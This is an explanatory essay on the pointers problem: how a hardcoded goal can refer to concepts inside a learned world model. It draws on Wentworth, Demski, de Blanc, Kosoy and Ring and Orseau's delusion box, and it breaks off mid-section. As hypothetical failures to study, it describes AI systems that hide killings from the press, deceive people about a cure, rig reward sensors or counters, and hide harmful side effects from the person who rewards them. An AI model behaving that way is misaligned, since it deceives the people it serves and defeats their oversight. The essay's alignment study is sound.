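# Pointing a hardcoded goal at concepts inside a learned world model

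## What it means to hardcode a goal in a system that learns its own model

A hardcoded goal is a reward function or utility function that programmers fix in code before an AI system has learned anything. This works for simple systems. A chess program's code, for example, defines checkmate, and the program plays towards it. Hardcoding a goal is harder when the system learns its own model of the world from data. The programmers then have to write a goal about people, houses or trees before the system represents any of these, and they cannot know what the representations will look like. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. A similar problem arises in biology, since a genome is also fixed before the brain learns anything.

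Suppose some programmers want an AI that values trees. They plan to give it a world model, the part of a system that predicts how the world behaves and what actions would lead to. A utility function will score each possible action by looking up how many trees the world model predicts there would be afterwards. The AI takes the action with the highest score, so the plan works only if the utility function can find the number of trees in the world model.

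### A model written by hand and a model learned from data

In one version of the project, the programmers write the world model themselves, as a simulation of a park. Every object in the park is a record with a field for its kind, and the whole goal fits on one line:

`utility = sum(1 for x in world.objects if x.kind == "tree")`

This works because the same people wrote the goal and the thing the goal refers to. But the simulation contains only what they thought to put in. If nobody wrote a record for bark beetles, the AI will never predict that beetles are about to kill the elms.

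In the other version, the programmers train a neural network on video of the park until it can predict what comes next. Its internal state at each moment is a list of, say, 4,096 numbers. Before training, the network's weights are random and no number in the list has anything to do with trees. After training, something in the list very likely does, because information about trees helps predict the video. It could be a single number or a faint pattern across three hundred of them. It could encode a count of the trees or their density in each patch of ground. The programmers have to write the goal before training, when all they can write is `utility = g(z)`, where `z` is the list and `g` is a function they don't have.

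Knowing more about the training method would not be enough to fill this gap. If we scramble any trained network's list of numbers in a reversible way and adjust the rest of the network to unscramble it, the predictions stay exactly the same. Training for good prediction therefore doesn't favor one location for "tree" over another. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that under certain minimality assumptions, two near-perfect agents must draw the same decision-relevant distinctions, but their encodings of those distinctions can still differ by an invertible recoding.

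Agents built on language models are even messier. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the parts of their world models are usually scattered across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

One compromise is to hand-code a single labelled "tree" variable and let the system learn everything else, but this may not keep the goal pointed at trees. The system has to be able to add variables, or it can't learn about beetles. It may eventually form an unlabelled variable that predicts trees better than the programmers' version, and use only that one in its reasoning. The goal would still depend on the labelled variable, which would then be unused or track the wrong things.

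### The terms

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines "world model" broadly enough to cover the various things people call by that name, including video generators, learned simulators and predictors of dynamics. The narrower sense given above, a predictor that a planner can use, is enough for the trees.

We use Zhu's notation from here on. At time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, and the AI receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera frame. The observation depends on the state but leaves most of it out. For example, trees behind the hill are part of $s_t$ but not $o_t$. The AI can use only its history $h_t$, which is every observation and action so far. A learned encoder $\phi$ compresses the history into the internal list of numbers, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats this list as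 an approximation to a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible world states given the history.

A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the system infers from observations and never observes directly. The number of trees in the park is one, and whether a person is happy is another. (Machine-learning papers often call the whole of $z_t$ the "latent state". The tree count is some function of that list, the unknown $g$ from before.)

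An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. Programmers chose the records and kinds that make up the hand-built park's ontology, but nobody chose the learned park's ontology. A pointer is a procedure that picks out one learned concept, or the thing in the world it stands for, so that a goal can use it. The test `x.kind == "tree"` is a trivially good pointer in the hand-built park. For the learned park, the programmers lack a pointer they can write before training that still picks out the right thing afterwards.

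This lack is easy to miss in textbook notation. Zhu writes the reward for a task as $r(s_t, a_t)$, a function of the true state and the action, and assumes for simplicity that somebody has supplied it. This is standard and harmless for Zhu's purposes, but code running inside the AI never receives $s_t$. It can compute only on $o_t$ or $z_t$, and the programmers know the format of only $o_t$.

### Why not do without a learned model

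The programmers could dodge all this by training a system that has no world model. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that simply react to it. For agents of any generality, this exit looks closed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. (The machine-learning conference ICML published the paper as *General agents need world models*.)

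The theorem rests on a fair number of assumptions. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. On every goal of this kind the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ measures how far it falls short. Given all that, anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$, with

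$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose planting an acorn yields a seedling with probability $P$. The agent is given a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: plant a fixed number of acorns and get at most $k$ seedlings, or plant the same number and get more than $k$. Its first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches gives an estimate of $P$. For example, if $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001.

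The result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues also prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still carry no information about the transition probabilities. They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the recovered model still grew more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

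*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later qualified the theorem. It shows that a suboptimal agent that is deterministic and looks only at the current state will fall short of any uniform standard of competence on some sufficiently deep goal. It replaces the general guarantee with a local one, in which good performance on goals that isolate a single transition guarantees only that the agent models that transition well. An agent could then have an excellent model of roads and a poor one of trees, if its tasks never depended on trees.

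The assumption that matters most for the tree project is that the agent observes the full state, because the trees behind the hill are hidden. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but its goals still refer to the true hidden states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has. Nayebi uses tests of what the agent can observe and reaches a weaker conclusion. To perform well, an agent must keep a belief-like memory of the past, but this does not in general allow anyone to recover the hidden dynamics, because different hidden worlds can look identical to the agent.

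The case for learned models is therefore good, but the theorem is less help with trees than its title suggests, because it is a result about behaviour. To extract the model, an experimenter gives the agent goals in terms of states the experimenter can already name, then watches what it does. Getting facts about trees this way requires already being able to give the agent goals about trees. The recovered model also doesn't favour any particular goal. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.

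### Goals about observations and goals about the world

At the start, the programmers can write one kind of tree goal, a goal computed from observations. They know the camera's format, so they can write a function that counts tree-shaped green blobs in each frame. But a large photograph of a forest placed in front of the lens would also score highly.

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, describes the general pattern in which training depends on sensor input, while the result people want, such as one apricot on a plate, is in the environment. A related entry on *ontology identification* uses AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, as an example. One can get AIXI to put plenty of pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam, but that is not the same as getting it to make diamonds.

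Diamond is a useful second example because it can be defined precisely, while "tree" is vague enough that a bonsai or a stump with two shoots may or may not count. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. It assumes an agent with unlimited computing power and no rival agents, and still counts the program that would maximise diamond as an unsolved problem. The definition is precise in the programmers' physics, but they still have to connect it to a model whose contents they have not seen.

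Showing the system labeled examples also doesn't settle whether its goal refers to objects in the world or to sensor data. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher who sorts objects into strawberries and non-strawberries for an AI to learn from. The teacher is looking at fruit, but the AI receives pixels from a webcam, so the labels fit "the thing that causes these pixels" and "pixels like these" equally well.

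In any of these cases, the hardcoded goal can be a reward function or a utility function. A reward function produces a number at each step, and training makes the behaviour that earned high numbers more likely. In *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent example of the learned design, the agent receives a reward and the next observation after each action, and the world model learns to predict the reward. A utility function scores possible futures, and a planner uses the scores to choose between actions.

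The difference shows up when the agent can tamper with the scoring. Suppose the reward comes from a device that counts the park's trees. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a post on specifying values robustly, observes that agents which maximise the reward they expect to receive have an incentive to hack whatever supplies it, which here is the counter. An agent that judges each plan by its current utility function lacks that incentive, because rigging the counter adds no trees to the park. This is an improvement, but it assumes a utility function that can count trees in a predicted future, which is the function `g` that the programmers could not write.

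Another drawback of goals that refer only to observations is that, as Cifuentes notes, an agent can pursue them optimally without any knowledge of the underlying world. A system that chases green blobs may therefore never need the concept of a tree.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

The question "Can we get the AI to value trees?" combines at least three questions, and people often mistake a yes to one for a yes to all of them.

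- Does the system form a concept of trees at all?
- Can code that the programmers wrote before training find that concept?
- Does the concept match what the programmers meant by "tree"?

Whether the concept forms depends on the data and the tasks. A system that learns from coarse satellite images might represent forest cover but not individual trees. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent will draw distinctions its goals never test. Most people would expect the concept of a tree to form, at least in a system trained on ordinary video, because trees are common and useful for prediction.

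Even if that bet is right and the network learns an excellent concept of trees, one that covers saplings and bare winter branches, the code the programmers wrote on day one still wouldn't specify where in the network to find it. Researchers who examine the network after training have a much easier task, because they can use pictures of trees to search for the concept. But a goal attached at that stage is no longer hardcoded in the sense used here.

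If the code does find a variable, it may be one that is active for trees and also for plastic trees, or for anything tall and green, or for scenes that a camera would record as wooded. The core of what John Wentworth calls the pointers problem, in *The Pointers Problem: Human Values Are A Function Of Humans' Latent Variables*, is whether any variable in the system corresponds to the one in the programmers' heads. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up post, aims to separate several related issues under that name, each of which some readers had taken to be the main one.

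A poor match can go unnoticed for a long time because it may barely reduce predictive accuracy. If the park has four plastic trees and nine thousand real ones (again, invented numbers), a variable that lumps them together predicts the video nearly as well as one that separates them. But a planner that maximises the variable searches for the future that scores highest, and it may favour plastic trees because they are cheap, need no water and never die.

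## The pointers problem, or what a goal over latent variables refers to

The programmers can say that a learned variable misclassifies plastic trees only if they have some idea of what the correct classification would be. They might use their own concept of a tree as the standard, but that concept is also a latent variable, in the world models in their heads, and it isn't obvious what it refers to outside those models. Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* discusses this question for an AI that tries to help a person whose world model differs from its own. The same difficulty arises for anyone who wants to transfer a goal from one world model to another.

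### A person as an ideal reasoner

Wentworth replaces the person with a textbook decision-maker. This agent's world model is a causal graph, a set of variables $X = (X_1, X_2, \dots)$ with arrows running from causes to effects and no loops. The agent keeps probabilities over the variables, updates them on evidence, and chooses the action $A$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(A)]$$

where $u$ is its utility function. The $do$ marks an action that the agent takes, as opposed to one it hears about. Hearing that someone has watered the elms is evidence of a drought, but deciding to water them is not. Real people are much messier than this. Still, if a difficulty already arises for an ideal reasoner, human irrationality isn't the cause of it.

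Most of the variables in the graph are latent. A person's eyes take in light, and the person infers trees, cars and other people from it. Atoms are latent too, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The utility function depends mostly on the true values of these latent variables. For example, someone who wants their friends to be happy doesn't just want them to look happy.

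The agent also never evaluates most of its own graph. Wentworth takes this idea from programming, where a few lines of code can represent an infinite list and the computer calculates only the entries the program uses. Suppose the utility is a sum, $u(X) = \sum_i f(X_i)$, and a decision affects only $X_3$. The agent can then compare its options by computing $f(X_3)$ for each and ignoring the other terms. Similarly, a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. An AI looking for the person's estimate of the stranger's happiness would not find one stored anywhere.

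So the agent acts on an expectation of its utility and may never learn the actual value. Wentworth later gave the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would care whether your name was on it, but if a technician left it off, you would probably never find out.

### The question about correspondence

The AI's world model has its own variables, $Y$. The AI can predict how each action will affect $Y$, probably better than the person can predict $X$. But $u$ takes $X$ as its input, and the AI's model may not contain $X$. Wentworth compares talk of "actually satisfying" human values in the real world to a type error, which is passing a function the wrong kind of input.

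The AI could get around this with a translation, a function $\tau$ that takes a state of its own model and returns values for the person's variables. It would then choose the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[u(\tau(Y)) \mid do(A)]$$

This report adds the notation $\tau$, but *The Pointers Problem* essentially poses the problem of finding it: which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model? Wentworth adds that we also have to define "correspond". In the park, the missing function `g` has two parts. The easy part is the utility function, which counts trees. The other part is $\tau$, which has to map 4,096 unlabelled numbers to something the programmers would recognise as trees.

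Without $\tau$, it isn't clear what learning a person's values would consist of. Wentworth compares this to an AI that is supposed to learn to imitate grep, a program that searches text, when the AI has no access to text and can't take it as input.

Some concepts have no counterpart to find. There probably isn't anything in the world for "ghost" or "perpetual motion machine" to refer to. Trees look more hopeful, because they form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different world model could notice this. (Natural latents are his and David Lorell's later attempt to say formally when two models will share a variable.)

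### Deaths and reports of deaths

The post opens with an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. In some of these worlds a genocide is under way, but people only notice it when the pictures happen to include news coverage of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people prefer worlds where genocides are kept out of the news.

A version with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, 1,000 people will be killed and newspapers will report 900 of the deaths. The AI can hide the killings, which cuts the reports to 10 and saves nobody. Or it can protect the victims, which cuts the deaths to 100 and the reports to 90. The person sees only the number of reports $R$. They know that newspapers normally report nine in ten deaths, so they estimate the number of deaths $D$ as $R/0.9$.

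| Action | Deaths $D$ | Reports $R$ | Person's estimate $R/0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hide the killings | 1,000 | 10 | about 11 |
| Protect the victims | 100 | 90 | 100 |

An AI that minimises the person's estimate will hide the killings, because 11 is less than 100, whereas an AI that minimises $D$ will protect the victims. The person's rule gives $\mathbb{E}[D \mid R]$, which is a sensible estimate as long as the newspapers work normally. Once the AI has interfered with the press, the right quantity is $\mathbb{E}[D \mid R, do(\text{hide})]$, which is 1,000 whatever the papers print.

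The natural fix is to have the AI describe its possible actions and let the person rank them. A person who hears "hide the killings" will reject it. Wentworth thinks this would work for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, an accurate model, and exact knowledge of where each action fits in that model. Ordinary people can't trace all the effects of a complicated plan, and their model may be wrong. Someone who doesn't know that press-licensing offices suppress reports may well approve a plan to open one. Some actions don't fit the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's.

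Even a more accurate model might help less than one would hope. People usually judge a model's accuracy by how well it predicts what they will see and hear. Here the model needs to get $D$ right, and it can predict the newspapers very well without doing that.

The example makes counting deaths look easier than it is, because its table has a column for them. The AI's own model might instead have variables for heartbeats or the chemistry of cells, and somebody has to supply the function that turns these into a number of deaths. This seems doable for deaths, despite some disagreement about brain death, but it would be much harder for happiness. Wentworth notes that the explanation in terms of an estimate drifting away from the real value assumes that there is a real value, and so assumes a solution to the pointers problem.

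### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

One might hope to recover the missing function by watching what the person does. A short calculation, which Wentworth gave in the discussion of his post, shows why this fails. Let $O$ be everything the agent will observe, and define a new utility function that depends only on observations and actions:

$$u'(o, a) = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid O = o, do(A = a)]$$

Averaging $u'$ over the possible observations gives back the original expected utility, so for every action $a$,

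$$\mathbb{E}[u'(O, a) \mid do(A=a)] = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(A=a)]$$

An agent with utility $u'$ therefore makes the same choices as an agent with utility $u$. The agent with $u$ cares about deaths, while the agent with $u'$ cares about newspaper reports and disregards them when it has censored the press. An AI trying to help these agents should treat them quite differently, but it could not tell them apart from any record of their choices.

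The happiness of people we will never meet is a more familiar example of the same gap. If nothing a person does affects a stranger's happiness, the person's choices carry no information about how much they value it, though Wentworth thinks people do value it. Even choices that do have an effect reveal little. If someone can give a dollar to any one of a hundred people and picks the third, we learn that they like this option best, but not how they would rank the other ninety-nine.

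### Demski's variations

Wentworth took the word "pointers" from Abram Demski's posts, including *Stable Pointers to Value II*. In *Clarifications/Variations*, the follow-up post mentioned earlier, Demski separates several problems that are easy to confuse. Goodhart's law is the background to all of them. Here it means that strong optimisation of an approximate goal usually has bad results, so being roughly right about a person's values isn't enough.

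- People lack the computing power to evaluate their own values, so somebody has to say what it would mean to evaluate them better. Demski calls this the problem of amplified values, and the hidden killings partly belong here.
- A "compressed pointer" is a goal such as "cooperate with whatever these people want", which could be far simpler than a full description of what they want. The designers would still have to say how the AI picks out the people and their wants.
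- Values may not be identifiable from data. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this. A person who pursues a goal competently and a person who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it would behave identically, and one description is about as simple as the other.
- The AI and the person may have different ontologies, so that the person values things the AI's model doesn't contain.
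- The AI may find it easier to change what people want than to give them what they want. If its goal is always to serve the person as they are right now, it gains nothing by manipulating their future wishes, but then its goal changes every time the person does.

Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about the mismatch between ontologies and partly about amplified values. The compressed pointer is the item closest to hardcoding, since programmers could conceivably write a short goal in advance. But "these people" and "want" are also latent variables, so a compressed pointer still needs a pointer to them.

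### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth's example of a mismatch is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, although ghosts don't exist. If the AI plans with the person's world model, it inherits the person's mistakes, so it will try to please ghosts and will also predict other things less accurately. For example, a plan that relies on nanotechnology would look useless in a model where nanotechnology has no effects. If the AI plans with its own model, it predicts well, but some of the inputs to the person's utility function are undefined. Improving the AI doesn't remove the dilemma, because its designers can't choose the model in the person's head.

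Demski accepts the common reply that the simple version is harmless, since nobody needs to make ghosts happy if there are none, but also gives a harder version. In it, people in a society justify honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. Someone there who learns that ghosts don't exist can no longer explain why any of this matters. Demski's final version addresses the objection that the AI only needs to predict the person's reaction, which their mind already determines. In this version, the person doesn't trust their own reaction, because they might give up honesty along with their belief in ghosts, and they would want to think carefully before anyone treated that as what they really value.

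A commenter on Demski's post doubted that real people are this fragile, because most of what someone cares about, such as protecting their family, doesn't take the ghost variable as an input and so isn't affected by losing it. This seems right for ghosts, but it is less reassuring if the missing variable is something like "person" or "happiness", which many human values do take as an input.

Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes insomnia, low mood, exhaustion and so on, but many psychologists think there is no hidden cause, only a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models those links in detail and has no variable for depression, while the people it works for can't follow the detail and just want depression gone. The AI could convince them that it had cured depression, which is the same failure as in the hidden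 killings example. Or it could adopt their cruder model and treat the condition less well than it could with its own. Neither is what they want, even though the AI's model leaves out nothing real.

### Translating a goal after an ontology shift

A single agent can run into the same mismatch if improving its model changes its ontology. After this ontology shift, the terms of its old goal may no longer have a clear meaning. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have specified through the movement of atoms. When the agent moves to quantum physics, its new model might not include atoms.

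De Blanc also proposed a way to construct $\tau$. (He calls it $\phi$, which already stands for the encoder here.) Programmers write a model by hand and define a utility function $U$ on its states. They then look for a map $\tau$ from the states of the new model to states of the old one, and the agent scores a new state by $U(\tau(\text{state}))$. The map can also send a new state to a probability distribution over old ones. De Blanc suggests that programmers could do this for a family of possible models before they switch the agent on, and the result would be a hardcoded goal of sorts.

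He restricts himself to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action $x$ has a matrix $T^x$ of transition probabilities between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' names. It should match the models exactly if their structures are identical, and almost exactly if their structures are almost identical.

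To get this, de Blanc adds a second map $\sigma$ from old states to new ones and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there, and translate the result back. The outcome should resemble what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which grows as one probability distribution does a worse job of predicting outcomes drawn from another, and he picks the maps that minimise the total:

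$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \sigma T_0^x \tau) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\tau) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \tau T_1^x \sigma) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\sigma)$$

(The formula as printed has an extra factor in each of the sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes clash. The version here follows his description in words.)

De Blanc tests this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. In the best result of ten runs, $\tau$ translated the cells like this:

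| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell is split about evenly between the two old middle cells. Translating the old utilities, $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, through $\tau$ gives $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

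The models match less closely than this suggests. An agent in new cell 2 that steps right ends up in new cell 3. Translated into the old model, it starts in old cell 2 and steps to old cell 3. De Blanc's $\sigma$ sends old cell 3 back to new cell 3 with probability only 0.283, and to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. Because the correct cell gets so little probability, this one step adds $\ln(1/0.283) \approx 1.26$ to the total. No map could avoid such mismatches altogether, because four cells can't reproduce the behaviour of five.

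The example is also about as favourable as it could be, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If $\tau$ sent the new right end to any other old cell, the old model would give zero probability to a signal the agent is certain to receive there, and the divergence would be infinite, so the sensors determine where $\tau$ sends the right end. The method does less well with the middle cells, which are latent because they all look the same to the agent. If the agent had wanted to be in old cell 2, its utilities would have been $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, and the translated ones would be $(0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0)$. The agent would now place about half value on being in the middle of the corridor. This is a side effect of how one cell split in two, and whether it makes sense depends on why the agent wanted to be in cell 2.

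Structure can also fail to distinguish things that the agent values differently. An old model might have one state for a diamond and another for a perfect fake, such that swapping the two leaves every matrix unchanged. Any map then scores exactly as well as the same map with diamond and fake exchanged, so the method can't identify the right one. Wentworth's worry about a smile that is really a grimace of pain has the same form, if the two differ only in something the model's structure doesn't capture.

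De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, covers only this one class of models, and is computationally infeasible for large ones. His program got stuck in several different local optima even with five cells. Some choices in the formula are somewhat arbitrary, such as giving every state equal weight however rarely the agent visits it. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or if the new model is continuous. As with the plastic trees, a planner would tend to seek out any terrible future that $\tau$ wrongly translates into a wonderful one.

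### Can a translation ignore what the agent wants?

De Blanc's formula doesn't depend on $U$, so the map is the same whether the agent wants to stand at the right end or stay away from it. In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues against this kind of approach in general. He doubts that there is a general way to find correspondences between models, and he doesn't think alignment needs one. He argues that the agent has preferences about how to handle a mismatch, so nobody should impose an answer from outside.

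Demski's argument starts from whether the person can trust the AI's beliefs. Suppose the AI is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person isn't. The person would think a plan that relies on the cheese was bad, even if the AI had their utility function exactly right. To the person, replacing their beliefs with the AI's is not obviously an improvement. Demski would have the AI adopt the person's prior, meaning the way they would update on evidence, along with their utility function. He thinks nothing is lost by doing this, because if the evidence would persuade the person to trust some machine-learned model, an AI with their prior would come to trust it too.

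Demski concedes that using human beliefs sounds like a terrible idea to most people, given how unreliable those beliefs are. He means the prior that people would endorse on reflection. He similarly suggests that you might decide a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression was a better judge than you of who is depressed, even if you couldn't follow the theory. An AI could earn the same trust. The test would be whether, according to human beliefs, the AI's model tracks the things people care about, not whether its estimates match theirs, since the AI could make them match by fooling people.

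Wentworth replied that a general method probably exists, provided it can sometimes return an error. For "ghost", it should report that it found no match rather than return the nearest thing. He expects errors to be fairly rare in practice if his views about natural abstractions are right. He agrees with Demski that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, and that a really good solution would need a theory of how people ought to revise their concepts.

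Wentworth and Demski therefore disagree less than it first seems. Both think that people's own preferences have to decide the cases where translation breaks down, but they disagree about how many such cases there are. Wentworth's method can settle most of what a goal refers to if "person", "pain" and "tree" translate cleanly, but much less if "happiness" comes back as an error. Somebody also has to decide how loose a match can be before it counts as an error. For example, depression matches a cluster of linked problems fairly well, and whether that is good enough seems to depend on what people wanted the concept for, which favours Demski.

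Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed Wentworth's post and judged the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had already asked nearly the same thing about a single agent that changes its model. She thinks the post mainly lacks an account of learning. A person has a prior over many world models rather than one fixed model, and their utility function has to make sense in all of them.

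Kosoy sketches how this could work. The agent starts with a deliberately loose model that leaves much of the world's behaviour open, and its rewards are defined on that model's states. Every more detailed hypothesis it might adopt includes its own map back to the loose model, much like $\tau$, and the map has to respect how states change over time. The goal therefore has a meaning under every hypothesis from the beginning, and the agent never faces a crisis. The drawback is that the loose model can never change. If dead ancestors were always somewhere in that model, happy or sad, the agent would have to interpret every possible world that way.

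Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should be given the person's prior, but notes that if the person already acts almost optimally given that prior, an AI with the same prior shouldn't be able to do any better. Her answer to this puzzle is that the AI has different inputs and outputs. In particular, it can use a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can. She leaves open what such an agent can be sure of learning. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations but disagree about the reward, no evidence would help decide between them. Her article *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies rewards that the agent can't perceive, and finds that the problem isn't learnable without certain assumptions about the reward function.

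### When the concept exists and nobody can point to it

One commenter asked Wentworth why this would be a problem for a highly capable AI, which would understand English and know what a person means by "happy" about as well as the person does. Wentworth answered that he needs the AI to do what he means, and that knowing what he means isn't enough to make it do so. Suppose developers have trained an AI to get him to press a button as often as possible, and he promises to press it in return for a fusion power generator design. The AI may know exactly what he wants, but it will still give him a design with harmful side effects if he is unlikely to notice them before he presses the button.

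The commenter thought this was a separate problem of motivation. An alien could come to fully understand human happiness over a long conversation and still not care about it, and ghosts have nothing to do with that. The distinction is fair, and Wentworth does exclude some things from the pointers problem, including how to get an AI to follow a specification once there is one. But he counts the specification itself as part of the problem, whether it consists of English commands, labelled examples or a list of neurons. In each case, somebody has to make sure it picks out the intended thing and nothing else.

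The commenter's premise is much easier to accept now than it was in 2020, because anyone can ask a language model about trees or happiness and get a sensible answer. But this doesn't help the programmers in the park, whose code has to be in place before the system has learned any English.

For Wentworth, then, whether a matching concept exists is only one part of the pointers problem. Nobody can construct a pointer to a concept that doesn't exist. A pointer should be possible in principle if the concept does exist, but somebody still has to know which variables make it up or have some other way of picking them out.

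## Goals that can be written before any concept is learned

The programmers in the park can't refer to trees in their code, but they can write many other goals before training starts. They know the format of the camera's output and how the system will update its beliefs and choose its actions, so they can write goals about these. They can also write instructions for the system to follow later, either to search the finished world model or to work out what some person wants. Connecting any of these goals to trees is harder.

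### Rewards that arrive through a sensor

AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has the simplest goal of this sort. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation that includes a number called the reward. AIXI considers every program $q$ that could have produced its observations so far and gives each one a prior weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The goal is the sum of the numbers on one input channel, so the code needs no concepts.

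The weakness is that an agent can satisfy the goal just as well by controlling the channel as by achieving what the channel was supposed to measure. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes Ring and Orseau's formal version of this problem. Along with each ordinary action, their agent can choose a function that rewrites its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau call this a delusion box.

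Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to the box being real. If it is real, the agent can use it to get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while honest work earns an average of, say, 0.8. Using the box therefore gives an expected reward of at least $p$ per step. Not using it gives at most $0.8p + (1-p)$, because honest work might earn up to 1 if the box is not real. Using the box is better once $p$ is above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. If the box is real, the agent can raise $p$ above that threshold by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

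They reach the same conclusion about an agent that scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Its score doesn't depend on rewards from outside, but a box that always showed it a blank screen would make its predictions perfect.

### Information gain

Prediction accuracy is a quantity the programmers can compute from the learner itself, without mentioning anything in the world. Information gain is another, and it handles the blank screen better. It measures how far the agent's beliefs about the possible hypotheses $q$ move when it sees a history $h$:

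$$D_{KL}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{prior}) = \sum_q p(q \mid h) \log_2 \frac{p(q \mid h)}{p(q)}$$

For example, suppose the agent thinks the elms are equally likely to have beetles or not, and a close look makes it 90% sure they do. The agent has gained $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.53 bits. A blank screen that the agent chose for itself gives 0 bits, because it would look the same either way.

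Ring and Orseau also studied a knowledge-seeking agent with utility $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the prior probability of the history $h$. If every hypothesis is a deterministic program, this utility ranks histories in the same order as information gain. Seeing $h$ eliminates the programs that would have produced something else and multiplies the probability of the others by $1/\rho(h)$. The information gain is then $-\log_2 \rho(h)$, which, like the utility, rises as $\rho(h)$ falls. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent won't consistently choose the delusion box.

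But a goal of learning as much as possible has little to do with keeping trees alive. The agent might learn a lot by felling an unusual elm and looking inside. Once it has learned all it can about the park, the park is no longer useful for its goal.

The score also depends on which hypotheses the programmers allow. If all the hypotheses are deterministic, a television showing random static is endlessly informative, because every frame eliminates most of the remaining hypotheses. An agent that can consider the hypothesis of pure noise would soon stop learning anything from the static.

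### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Let $A$ be the agent's action, or a sequence of actions it plans in advance, and let $S$ be the state of its sensors afterwards. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between them:

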